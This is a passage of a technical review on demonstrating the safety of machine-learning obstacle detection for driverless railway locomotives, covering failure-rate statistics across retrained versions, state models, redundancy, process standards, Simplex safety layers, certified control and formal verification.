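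The calculation again allows for the possibility that the old version was excellent and the new one is not. With enough old evidence, this possibility dominates the result, so more failure-free miles with the old version increase the number of failure-free miles the new version needs.

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes this effect with a stronger assumption, called unconditional improvement. The assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one must not depend on how safe the old one is. Suppose the railway adds an independent device that can only apply the brakes. If stopping is always safe, the new system can fail dangerously only in situations where the old one would have failed too. Some doubt remains because the engineers may have made a mistake in the analysis or the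 installation.

If φ is the assessor's confidence in the improvement, and the old version has an unlimited failure-free record, confidence in the new version after T hours of its own is at least

φ e^(−T/10⁷) / [φ e^(−T/10⁷) + (1 − φ) e^(−T/10⁶)]

for the locomotive's figures. At T = 0 this equals φ. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the change did no harm can therefore never get above 90 per cent from old evidence alone, and needs 830,000 hours with the new version to reach 95 per cent. An assessor who is already 95 per cent sure needs none.

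The value of the old evidence then depends on φ, and the best basis for φ is a record of how often similar changes made similar systems worse. Adding a safety device may rarely do so. But a retrained network can fail where the old one succeeded, because no design rule prevents this. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, every type of update led to failure in at least one scenario that the original had passed, and PlanTF's driving score was lower after each of the 12 training runs. The driving score is not λ, but with such a record an assessor could hardly justify a φ of 90 per cent.

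Doubts about safety accumulate over a series of updates. If each monthly update has a 1 per cent chance of making the locomotive less safe, and the updates are independent, there is an 11 per cent chance that at least one does so within a year. At 5 per cent per update, the chance is 46 per cent. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe their results as a first step towards handling many changes, including those meant to improve performance rather than safety.

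Repeated testing has a similar weakness. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that a limit on the risk in one round of updates does not guarantee the same limit over the system's lifetime. Suppose a version that is too dangerous has a 5 per cent chance of passing the release test. If the developers submit 20 such versions over the years, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Reusing the same test cases makes this worse, because developers gradually adjust the network to them.

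### Why a falling failure trend is not enough

If each new version has failed less often than the last, it is tempting to project the trend forward. Reliability growth models do this. They assume that every failure exposes a fault, that developers then try to repair it, and that the time between failures therefore tends to grow. One of the simplest, the Goel–Okumoto model, gives the failure rate after t miles as

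r(t) = a b e^(−bt)

where a is the total number of failures that would eventually occur and b determines how quickly the rate falls. The analyst chooses a and b to fit the failures so far, then calculates when the next one is likely.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied eight such models to 51 months of Waymo's early road tests, which included 528 disengagements (occasions when a human driver took over from the machine). The models disagreed, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After each model was corrected for its past errors, the better ones predicted a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement, but the Goel–Okumoto model remained too optimistic.

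Such a forecast is weak evidence about safety, partly because disengagements are not the same as dangerous failures. Drivers sometimes take over when they don't need to, and sometimes neither the driver nor the car notices a danger that happens to pass. As the car improves, drivers may also trust it more and watch it less closely, so disengagements can fall faster than dangerous situations do.

A more basic problem is that a trend across versions does not set an upper bound on the latest version's failure rate. The Goel–Okumoto formula assumes that the rate can only fall, which rules out a harmful update. Other models are less rigid, but with them too the analyst learns about a new version only from its failures. Zhao and colleagues (2020) suggest that a forecast could still serve as a prior belief in CBI, provided that the model's very confident predictions have proved right in the past,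 but researchers have rarely checked whether they have.

If an update made disengagements ten times as frequent, the company would probably find out within a few thousand miles. Dangerous failures are much rarer. Suppose an update raises a locomotive's λ from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ per hour. The fleet of 500 would run for an average of two weeks before its first dangerous failure, and the three locomotives at Luzhskaya for almost seven years. Until that failure, the forecast would be as favourable as before.

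## Do state models and process evidence do better?

Operating hours lose much of their value as evidence with every new version, so evidence that depends less on them would help. Shubinsky and colleagues propose two kinds. One is an analytical model of the locomotive, which the analyst can update after a change by replacing a few numbers and recalculating. The other is evidence about the development process.

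### Drawing the system as a graph

A state model shows the conditions a system can be in and how it moves from one to another. In a Markov model, the chance of leaving a state in the next hour is the same however long the system has been there. This assumption suits electronic parts that fail at random, but not repairs, which may take an hour if a spare is available or a week if someone has to correct the software. A semi-Markov model allows any distribution for the time spent in a state.

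Shubinsky and colleagues call their method heuristic because the analyst uses experience to decide which states and transitions to include. It has nine steps:

1. Draw the graph of the system's states.
2. Describe each state and transition mathematically.
3. Write the equations for the safety figures.
4. Ask experts to estimate missing data.
5. Calculate, and analyse the results.
6. Find the factors that matter most.
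7. Simplify the formulas while keeping the error acceptable.
8. Compare the result with the required safety integrity level (SIL).
9. Stop if the result inspires confidence. Otherwise, improve the graph and start again.

An analyst with reliable data can leave out the expert estimates and some of the later steps. The last step is open to bias, because an analyst who hopes for SIL 3 is more likely to look for mistakes in a graph that gives SIL 1. A second team could draw its own graph from the same description to guard against this.

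A graph can represent parts in different places and show what happens when one of them fails, so the method addresses one of the researchers' complaints about the other methods well. It does not deal with unknown vulnerabilities, because the calculation gives a weakness a probability of zero if nobody draws a state for it. For the Hong Kong metro, the graph would have needed a state in which the second backup was in charge without data for the crossover.

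### A small version for the locomotive

The researchers' main example has three parts: a control unit that makes the locomotive obey signals, a machine vision system, and a protection device that monitors the control unit. Each part either works or has failed, which gives eight states.

| Failed parts | What happens |
|---|---|
| None | The locomotive runs normally, at what the researchers call SIL 3 |
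| Any one, or the protection device and one other | It keeps running at a lower level of safety |
| Control unit and vision | The driver takes over (a "safe failure") |
| All three | The locomotive has to stop (a "dangerous failure") |

The last state includes an undetected control unit failure, in which case nobody would know that the locomotive should stop. The state also covers cases where the locomotive does stop, which are odd to call dangerous, and the researchers leave open how critical the state is.

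Let p, c and v be the failure rates of the protection device, the control unit and the vision system. The mean time before anything fails is

T = 1/(p + c + v)

Shubinsky and colleagues set p at 10⁻⁸ per hour. If c is 10⁻⁵, v is 2 × 10⁻⁵, and every repair takes a day on average, then T is about 33,300 hours, a third of the control unit's mean time to failure of 100,000 hours.

The researchers use this formula to reach their main result, that the extra checks raise the system from SIL 2 to SIL 3 for over a quarter of the control unit's mean time to failure. If the protection device hardly ever fails, this result holds whenever the vision system fails less than three times as often as the control unit. However, the formula gives only the time for which all three parts work. The researchers rate that state SIL 3 because, in their view, a single-channel control unit cannot exceed SIL 2 alone,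 but regular checks of its work act as a "virtual" second channel.

To find how long the system takes to reach some later state, the analyst solves

Tᵢ = mᵢ + Σ qᵢⱼ Tⱼ

for every state i. Here Tᵢ is the mean time to get there from state i, mᵢ is the mean time spent in i, and qᵢⱼ is the chance that the system moves to j next.

Take the state in which the driver has to take over. The first part to fail is the control unit in a third of cases and the vision system in the other two-thirds. During a one-day repair of the control unit, the vision system fails with a probability of 24 × 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.00048. During a repair of the vision system, the control unit fails with a probability of 0.00024. A first failure therefore leads to a second with probability

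⅓ × 0.00048 + ⅔ × 0.00024 = 0.00032

and the mean time until the driver takes over is about 33,300/0.00032, or 104 million hours. For the failure of all three parts, the same method gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ hours, or 33 billion years.

A locomotive will not run safely for 33 billion years, so the model must leave out failures that would happen sooner. For example, it omits common-cause failures. A power fault that disabled all three parts once in ten million hours would make the last state about 30 million times more frequent.

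The researchers' other main result is that the locomotive can run about three times longer before it has to stop. They do not state the baseline, but a factor of three appears in their formulas. If the protection device hardly ever fails, the mean time to a complete stop is about 1 + 2c/v times the mean time until the driver takes over. This ratio is 3 if the control unit and the vision system fail equally often, and 2 with the rates used here. Running longer without a forced stop is useful to a railway, but it does not by itself make the locomotive safer.

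The accuracy of these formulas is also unclear. The 2024 paper puts their error within "the first order of magnitude", but it also uses the phrase "first order of smallness", which would mean only that the researchers left out small terms. An error of an order of magnitude would be as large as the gain from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

### What if nobody notices the failure?

For all these figures, Shubinsky and colleagues assume that the system detects practically every failure of the control unit and the vision system. They justify this assumption with two checks. The protection device tests the control unit with known instructions, and the system regularly compares the control unit's results with those of the vision system.

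If the checks instead catch only a share D of the failures, and the locomotive keeps running as usual after the rest, it fails dangerously at a rate of about (c + v)(1 − D).

| Failures detected | Dangerous failures per hour | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | beyond SIL 4 |
| 99.99% | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| 99.9% | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
| 99% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| 90% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |

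Missing one failure in 10,000 instead of none makes the locomotive about a million times more dangerous. Each further tenfold increase in missed failures lowers the safety level by one. The protection device's low failure rate, 10⁻⁸, hardly affects the result.

The researchers' graph does not show this effect for the vision system. It counts an undetected vision failure as safe because the failure leads to the state in which the driver has taken over. But nobody would have a reason to call the driver if the failure went unnoticed. An alert driver in the cab might see the danger anyway, whereas a locomotive with nobody on board would keep going. The researchers do say that prototypes have shown such systems cannot be fully trusted without an operator.

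Shubinsky and colleagues' 2023 paper on devices that count the axles of passing trains shows how much depends on detection even for simpler equipment. A train's onboard computer has the correct number of axles and can check every count against it. With this check, cheap single-channel counters could reach the same mean time between dangerous failures as dual-channel ones, 170 million hours, if the chance of avoiding a false match was 0.9999. For a camera image, there is no known number that would show whether the network has overlooked someone.

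A check on a vision network can also go wrong. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes simulations of a train that uses AI to recognise signals, with 500 runs for each combination of two checks. One check accepted signals only at their known positions, and the other required more evidence for each detection. Both removed false detections of stop signals, but using them together gave worse results than using the position check alone. The second check rejected many correct detections of stop signals. The train could also still run past a signal that the network had missed, and dangerous situations remained likely.

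Demonstrating a high detection rate, like demonstrating that two channels are independent, saves no testing time. In the earlier shunting example, other checks would have to catch 99.9 per cent of the cameras' misses to reach the SIL 3 limit. Showing this would require about 3,000 misses, all of them caught. At one miss every 10,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours, as long as demonstrating SIL 3 directly.

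### A second model, with weather and a control centre

Shubinsky and colleagues have also drawn a graph of the whole system, including trackside cameras, the control centre and bad weather. They doubt that repairs and weather occur at constant rates, but assume it anyway because a realistic description would be too hard to use. If the weather stays good and the train's protection system meets its standard, the probability of a dangerous failure within t hours is approximately

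G(t) ≈ λt/2

where λ, in this formula only, is the failure rate of the machine vision equipment.

With the vision failure rate from the small example, 2 × 10⁻⁵, the whole system would fail dangerously 10⁻⁵ times per hour, which is ten times the SIL 2 limit. For the system to reach even the upper limit of SIL 3, the vision equipment would have to fail less often than once in five million hours.

The researchers also conclude that the machine vision should meet SIL 4. Their argument then depends on the part of the system for which evidence is hardest to find, and a railway that had this evidence would hardly need the rest of the argument.

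The graph is more useful for comparing designs. The researchers say that they want to identify the factors that matter most, and that accurate prediction is very difficult without practical data. In the three-part model, for example, cutting the repair time after a dangerous failure from a week to an hour makes the "hazard coefficient", the probability that the system is in the dangerous state, almost 30 times smaller. A railway can use this result to decide whether to keep spare parts in the yard, even if all the failure rates are somewhat wrong.

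### Giving the network a share of the permitted failures

When Braband and Schäbe reserve part of the permitted failure rate for the network's errors, they do not assume that other equipment will catch them. They treat the learned component as a statistical model, and their example is much simpler than a vision network. A program measures one number for each object and calls the object "right" if the number exceeds a threshold z, and "left" otherwise. If the numbers for left objects follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the chance of calling a left object "right" is

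α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value.

The program must estimate m and σ from a sample, so the assessor uses the least favourable values within their confidence limits. Each of the two limits has a probability γ of being wrong. The network's total share of the budget is therefore α + 2γ.

A SIL 1 function that acts only on demand may fail in up to 10 per cent of cases. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the algorithm, and split the second half as

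0.05 = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125

To keep α at 0.025, the threshold must be 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. The total allowance for SIL 4 is 0.0001, so with the same split α falls to 0.000025 and the threshold moves to 4.06 standard deviations. Even a sample of 10,000 left objects would probably contain none that far out, so the answer depends almost entirely on whether the distribution is normal. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic and warn that nobody can assume normality in practice. Nobody knows a comparable formula for the images a locomotive's cameras record.

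The proposal is more honest than treating the network as ordinary software with negligible errors, but it makes the requirement stricter. Suppose the railway reserves half of the SIL 2 limit for overlooked people, and the locomotive meets a person on its track every 100 hours. The locomotive may then miss at most one person in 20,000, rather than the one in 10,000 that the full limit would allow. Demonstrating this directly would take 60,000 encounters without a miss.

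### Six channels that must all fail

The most optimistic calculation is in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023), which considers driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h on ordinary lines. It concludes that cameras alone could already meet a target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3.

The detection module has two channels. One uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, and the module signals an obstacle if either channel detects one. A device called a voter compares the outputs of three such modules and brakes the train as soon as they disagree. The train therefore runs into an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

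Gleirscher and colleagues judge from published results that no single channel can yet keep its miss rate for obstacles below 2 per cent. They use 4 per cent in their calculations and assume that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice a day.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing an obstacle | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module (two channels) | 0.04² = 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
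| Three modules (six channels) | 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The paper reports 6 × 10⁻⁵ for one module, but its inputs give the figure in the table. The error does not affect the final result, which is about 300 times better than the target.

If the six channels failed independently, each could miss one obstacle in ten and the system would still meet the target. But if one obstacle in 1,000 had some feature that made all six miss it, the rate would be about 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 800 times the target. To stay within the target, the designers would have to ensure that fewer than about one obstacle in 830,000 had such a feature.

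Gleirscher and colleagues recognise the problem and propose testing whether the channels are independent. For each test image, a program finds the pixels that most affected each channel's output. A standard statistical test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are related, and if they are, the developers retrain or redesign the network. But two channels can use different pixels and still both miss a person in dark clothing. The test might also reject channels that work correctly, because two good channels should both use the pixels that show the person.

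They account for bad weather by assuming that at least one channel will detect when fog or snow has spoiled its images and will stop the train. This assumption is plausible when fog is so thick that the image shows no shapes, but less so in thinner fog, where the rails may still be visible when a person further away is not.

The design also has a practical drawback, because a false alarm from any of the six channels stops the train. If each channel raised one every 100 hours, the train would brake unnecessarily about every 17 hours.

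Gleirscher and colleagues also propose tests to estimate each channel's error rate, using the coupon collector's problem to look for kinds of obstacle that the network has not learned to recognise. The calculation leaves the error rates as unknowns, so a railway can insert its own measurements later. It is a good way to work out what the channels would have to achieve, but the published figure of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ does not come from tests of a real six-channel system.

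### Evidence about how the system was made

Shubinsky and colleagues want process evidence beside their graph because the changing algorithms make any direct assessment uncertain.

In European railways, EN 50129 sets out the safety case for electronic signalling equipment, which must include reports on quality management, safety management and the technical details of the equipment. EN 50716, published in 2023, covers software development and specifies which techniques to use at each safety integrity level. For the command that applies the locomotive's brakes, the evidence might include the written requirement, the code that implements it, the test of that code and a review by someone who did not write the code.

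Process evidence has an advantage for a system that changes, because a railway that retrains its network every month can follow the same procedure each time. Process evidence can also expose gaps that no trial has reached. In Hong Kong, a careful review of the supplier's risk assessment could have revealed that it did not fully cover the second backup.

However, it does not produce a failure rate. A developer who uses all the techniques for SIL 2 still has not measured whether the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour. Shubinsky and colleagues write that the recommended procedures significantly improve confidence, but do not say by how much.

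Some experience suggests that the rules work for conventional equipment. At Sizewell B, later tests supported a modest reliability figure that regulators had accepted partly because of the development process. Shubinsky and colleagues report in their 2023 paper that Russian railways use more than 30,000 dual-channel protection systems on trains and hundreds of computer-controlled stations, and have had no dangerous failure in over 30 years. If each onboard system had run for only 1,000 hours a year for ten years, together they would have run for 300 million hours, enough to support the SIL 4 limit.

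That record is impressive if someone would have noticed every failure. But it does not separate the effect of the development process from that of the two channels, and it comes from programs whose behaviour people specified. To learn whether the process predicts failure rates, researchers would have to compare many products developed under different rules, including products that later failed.

### What changes with machine learning

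Much of the usual process evidence does not exist for a neural network. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, explain that a reviewer can trace an ordinary requirement to the code that implements it, but cannot trace "recognise a crouching person" to particular parameters. Reviewers also cannot check whether the network is correct and consistent by reading it. EN 50716 mentions AI but does not explain how to develop or approve it.

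Russia has the same problem. Engineers at NIIAS, the institute where Shubinsky and Rozenberg work, write that the Russian versions of the international standards do not cover machine vision. Попов, Родиманова and Раков add in *Методы обеспечения функциональной безопасности инновационных систем на примере СККСП* that there is no formalised approach to verifying such systems.

Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the operating conditions into many small sets, such as people beside wagons in light rain at dusk. Developers can then write a requirement for each set, check that the training data include it and test the network on it. This restores part of the link between requirements and tests. They expect this method to support only a low level of safety integrity for the network alone, so the rest of the system would have to compensate for the network's remaining errors.

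*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes a fuller approach from the safe.trAIn project. It uses a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", which are properties of machine learning that can make a system unsafe. The project turned each concern into checkable requirements and assigned the checks to stages of development. Much of the evidence comes from software that automatically repeats the checks for each new version.

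| How the project deals with the concern | Concerns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, documents and established development practice | 8 | Untrustworthy data sources, poor choice of model |
| Measurements of the data and the network | 7 | Wrong labels, lack of robustness |
| Tests on the real hardware or in the field | 2 | Slow computers, unexpected data in operation |
| Not shown to be under control | 4 | Rare cases, synthetic data, uncertainty, drift |
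| Judged irrelevant | 1 | Changes in what counts as an obstacle |

This is clearly better than a general promise to follow good practice, because an assessor can see which concerns have evidence and which do not. But the list may be incomplete, as Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge. Experts also have to choose many of the thresholds, and it is often unclear how a given score, such as one for robustness, affects the train's safety.

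The four concerns remain open for different reasons. The project did not address uncertainty. Methods exist for dealing with drift, but the project did not apply them to its train. Zeller and Schnitzer know of no published work that convincingly shows the gap between synthetic and real data to be harmless. For rare cases, developers would need a way to find them within the stated operating conditions, and a monitor that reliably recognises, while the train is running, situations missing from the training data.

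## Can a fixed safety layer or a formal proof carry the claim?

Retraining would weaken a safety case less if the case did not depend on the learned part. A railway could then let the vision network change and base the safety claim on a safety layer, a simpler, fixed part that checks or overrides the network while the system runs.

Railways already have a fixed safety layer called automatic train protection, which brakes a train that goes too fast, whether a person or a computer is driving. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) treats it as an independent barrier and accounts for it when working out how safe the automated functions must be. Train protection works well because it needs only the train's speed and the speed limit. Ordinary equipment can supply both, whereas detecting a person on the track is much harder.

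### The Simplex architecture

Many safety layers for learned controllers follow the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

1. An advanced controller does the work well, but nobody can guarantee that it is safe.
2. A backup controller is simple enough to analyse and often does little more than stop the machine.
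3. A monitor decides which of the two is in control.

Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on critical equipment and to update control software during operation, so it suits a part that keeps changing. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777. A complex controller flies the aircraft, while a second one based on the older 747 keeps it within the limits of the earlier design.

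The switching rule matters most. A backup cannot prevent a collision if it takes over when a locomotive is ten metres from a wagon and moving at 25 km/h. Engineers therefore calculate the recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can still keep the system safe, and the monitor must switch to the backup before the system leaves that region.

Nesti and colleagues built two examples. For a pendulum that has to stay upright, they calculated the region from the equations of motion, using a method that never overestimates its size. For a small rover, they had no equations that covered every dangerous situation, so they set limits on speed and distance to obstacles. They ran the network and the safety functions on the same chip but kept them strictly separate, so that a crash or cyberattack on the network's side would not disable the backup. The backup can also take over if the network's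 output arrives too late.

### When must the layer brake?

For the shunting locomotive, the backup is the brake and the recovery region follows from school physics. At speed v, with reaction time t and deceleration a, the locomotive needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Suppose a vehicle runs at 25 km/h, or 6.9 metres per second. It takes 2 seconds from sensing an obstacle to full braking, and the brakes then reduce its speed by 0.5 metres per second every second. It covers 14 metres before the brakes act and 48 metres while braking. The fixed safety layer must therefore trigger the brakes when an obstacle is 62 metres away, regardless of the learned part's output.

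| Speed | Dry rails (0.5 m/s²) | Wet rails (0.3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 13 m | 18 m |
| 25 km/h | 62 m | 94 m |
| 40 km/h | 146 m | 228 m |

A layer with the 200-metre range of the onboard unit at Luzhskaya could not allow 40 km/h on wet rails.

If the monitor checks twice a second, it must allow for the 3.5 metres that the locomotive travels between checks. If a wagon is rolling towards the locomotive at 5 km/h, it covers another 22 metres while the locomotive stops, so the layer must brake at 84 metres. If someone steps onto the track 20 metres ahead, braking cannot prevent a collision unless the person moves away, and the safety case has to exclude this situation or deal with it another way.

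This rule stays valid however often the railway retrains the network, but the failure rate of the whole system may change. Suppose that once every 100 hours the learned part makes an error that would cause a collision if the layer didn't catch it. To meet the SIL 2 limit, the layer can miss at most one such error in 10,000. If a new version makes these errors ten times as often, the system with the same layer will fail ten times as often. The claim is independent of the learned part only if the layer works in every case within the stated conditions. Physics can support this for the braking distance, but the layer must also detect the obstacle.

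### Detecting obstacles without learning

Shubinsky and colleagues combine machine vision with train protection devices and manual control by a driver. They check the vision system against masts and signals at known positions, and the result could also set a speed limit. If the furthest mast it can detect is 40 metres away, the locomotive should go no faster than 19 km/h on dry rails. This check shows how far the cameras can see, but not that the track is clear.

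Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, give the layer its own obstacle detector, which uses no learning. It relies on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and groups the reflections by their geometry. The researchers analysed this program and showed that, under stated conditions, it always detects an obstacle at distance x whose height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

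where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. Suppose k is 0.005 and b is 10 centimetres. A person lying on the track, 30 centimetres high, is then certain to be detected only within 40 metres, which again limits the locomotive to 19 km/h.

The detector finds obstacles without identifying them. Bansal and colleagues argue that avoiding a collision does not require identifying objects, and that the attempt can cause harm. Investigators have published reports on four fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In three, the system failed to detect an obstacle, and in the fourth it disregarded a pedestrian after changing its classification of her. The disadvantage of not identifying objects is that the layer also stops for a large plastic bag.

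*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) is a later version that addresses needless stops. In simulation, the researchers made a learned driving system miss an obstacle and ran each case ten times.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With the original safety layer | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
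| With the new safety layer | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Ten runs without a collision show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the collision rate is below 26 per cent. The safety claim rests on the geometric analysis, which assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away, although people in a yard cannot be relied on to do either.

The new layer does better because it uses the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane but only releases the accelerator for obstacles in the next lane. Safety standards normally forbid a layer to rely on learned outputs. The researchers prove that a layer may use such an output if no information flows between the function that supplies it and the function the layer protects. In their experiment, however, a single network produced both the lanes and the obstacles. Glare could make the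 network miss an obstacle and misplace the lane at the same time. The old layer would then brake, but the new one might not. The researchers accept this as a small loss of robustness. A railway could avoid the problem, because a map and the positions of the switches show where the locomotive will go.

### Making the learned part supply evidence

Jackson and colleagues doubt that a conventional monitor for cars can be simple enough to verify while intervening only when necessary and preventing accidents in a wide range of ordinary conditions. These aims conflict in snow. A monitor that brakes for a few nearby laser reflections will brake for snowflakes, but one that needs many reflections may miss a motorcycle. A program that can tell snowflakes from a motorcycle may be too complex to verify.

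Their alternative, certified control, relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The main controller can use any method, including learning, to work out that the road is clear. It then sends the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action and a selection of laser measurements. The sensor digitally signs each measurement, so the controller can select measurements but can't forge them.

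A laser pulse that travels 70 metres before it hits something shows that nothing blocked that line for 70 metres. The monitor checks three things:

- Every selected point is further away than the stopping distance.
- The points cover the full width and height of the lane.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are below a set limit.

If all three hold, no obstacle that is both wider and taller than the gaps can be within the stopping distance. The controller can leave out reflections from snowflakes because enough pulses pass between them. If it wrongly leaves out a fallen branch, a gap appears and the monitor rejects the certificate. The method worked in both cases on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches.

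The monitor has 32 lines of code and the controller has 2,162, although this controller contains no machine learning. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code performs the checks correctly. They used an automatic solver to confirm that, for certificates of up to 100 points, the checks rule out such obstacles.

The guarantee covers only obstacles larger than the gaps between the laser's rows, and these gaps widen with distance. If the rows are half a degree apart, the gaps are 54 centimetres high at 62 metres, so a person lying on the track could fit inside one. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors and brakes work, which the monitor cannot check.

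### A railway version

*New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025) describes a proof of concept that applies the same principle to tracks. The work was presented in July 2025 at the International Union of Railways (UIC) high-speed rail congress in Beijing. A neural network finds the track in one camera's image and proposes a path. A conventional program then looks for rails along both edges of this path in a second camera's image. It checks that the rails are parallel and 1,435 millimetres apart, and that they curve and slope no more than a real track can. From this geometry it calculates how far ahead the track is clear, and it reports zero if any check fails.

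The network learned from only 650 images, taken from a train simulation game, and was about 90 per cent accurate. That is far too low for a safety function, but the safety argument doesn't depend on the network's accuracy, because a wrong path should fail the checks and stop the train.

The argument depends on Henon's claim that only a free track can look like two parallel lines this far apart. That claim is too strong. Suppose the camera is 3 metres above the track, and a person 1.8 metres tall and half a metre wide stands midway between the rails. The person blocks the camera's view of a strip of ground at most 0.5 × 3/(3 − 1.8), or 1.25 metres, wide. Both rails remain visible along their whole length, so a program that checks only the rails would report a free track. The program would also have to check the space between and above the rails, for example with a lidar certificate. Henon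 presents the work as a demonstration, not a product, and says that a real system would combine several kinds of sensor.

Safety also depends on which decision needs evidence. In both designs, the vehicle stops if the evidence is missing. In the simulated train from *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, the evidence check also applied to stop signals, so the train could pass a stop signal that the check had wrongly rejected. The table gives the results with and without this check and the check on signal positions.

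| Checks in use | Runs without a dangerous situation | Average distance (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6 |
| Known positions | 82.8% | 248 |
| Evidence for each signal | 63.2% | 221 |
| Both | 63.0% | 217 |
| Both, but no evidence needed for stop signals | 80.4% | 247 |

Adding the evidence check to the position check cut the number of correct detections from 9,155 to 2,094. Exempting stop signals undid most of the harm. The train in the first row was perfectly safe only because it always halted early at a nonexistent stop signal, so a safety score needs a measure of usefulness beside it.

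### Correcting commands gradually

Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to the other. A safety filter instead changes the learned controller's command as little as necessary, and many filters use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the system's state that is positive or zero in a set of safe states and negative in every dangerous one. The filter enforces

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive constant α (more generally, α can be an increasing function of h). As h approaches zero, it may fall only more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative.

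For the locomotive, h can be the spare distance, which is the distance to the obstacle minus the 62 metres the locomotive needs to stop from 25 km/h. Suppose α is 0.5 per second. At 76 metres from the obstacle, the filter still allows a steady 25 km/h. If the locomotive is still going that fast closer in, the filter requires a deceleration of at least 0.28 m/s² at 67 metres and at least 0.44 m/s² at 62 metres. Beyond 76 metres the filter changes nothing, which *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) presents as a way to avoid unnecessary caution.

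The guarantee holds only if the brakes can do what the filter requires. On wet rails that allow only 0.3 m/s², they can't provide the required 0.44 m/s². *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) derives conditions under which a permitted command always exists despite such limits, but only for systems with linear equations. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) shows that some common filters amplify sensor noise until they require more than the equipment can deliver. Smoothing the measurements first helps, but it weakens control or safety.

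Filters can also chatter, correcting the command back and forth in quick succession. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives this as one reason to prefer Simplex on small computers. Switching can cause problems in Simplex too. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable.

### When stopping is the wrong response

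If a layer needlessly halts the locomotive twice an hour for five minutes each time, the railway loses a sixth of its working time. A remote operator who spends the day overruling false alarms may eventually overrule a correct one. On a motorway, sudden needless braking is itself dangerous. Jackson and colleagues point out that handing over to a human is also risky, because people who only supervise become less attentive.

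Stopping is sometimes the wrong response even to a correct alarm. A train with a fire on board should normally leave a tunnel before it stops, and a locomotive that loses its radio link on a level crossing should clear the crossing first. The safety layer must therefore account for tunnels, crossings and fires, which makes it more complex.

Safety layers can also conflict even when each is sensible on its own. Suppose five power stations can supply 100 megawatts each and customers need 450. If one station's protection disconnects it because of a fault, the other four can supply only 400. The grid frequency then falls, and their protection may disconnect them too, causing a blackout even though each device protected its own station correctly.

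### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof shows that a statement holds for every case in a defined set, including cases that no test has tried. For example, a prover could show that a small network that turns speed and distance into a brake command always brakes fully when the distance is below the stopping distance. The proof would cover every combination of speed and distance at once.

Such proofs quickly become difficult as networks grow. In a common type of network, each neuron is either active or off, and for any given pattern of active neurons the network reduces to a linear formula. A prover can check each formula easily, but a network with 128 neurons has up to 2¹²⁸ patterns, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Good provers rule out most of them without checking each one.

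Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give an example where formal verification stops working. A satellite has to approach another one without leaving a safe corridor, and a neural network serves as the barrier function. They used an existing tool to check networks of four sizes.

| Layers × neurons per layer | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
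| 2 × 8 | proved safe | 50 seconds |
| 4 × 8 | proved safe | 4 minutes |
| 8 × 16 | no answer | over 2 hours |
| 16 × 16 | error found | 6 seconds |

The largest network took the least time because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim. The satellite's state has only six numbers, while a camera image has millions, and networks for vision can have millions of neurons.

Vision also lacks a precise statement of correct behaviour to prove, so proofs usually establish something narrower, such as that small changes to one particular image do not alter the network's answer. Such a proof does not cover the next image the network receives.

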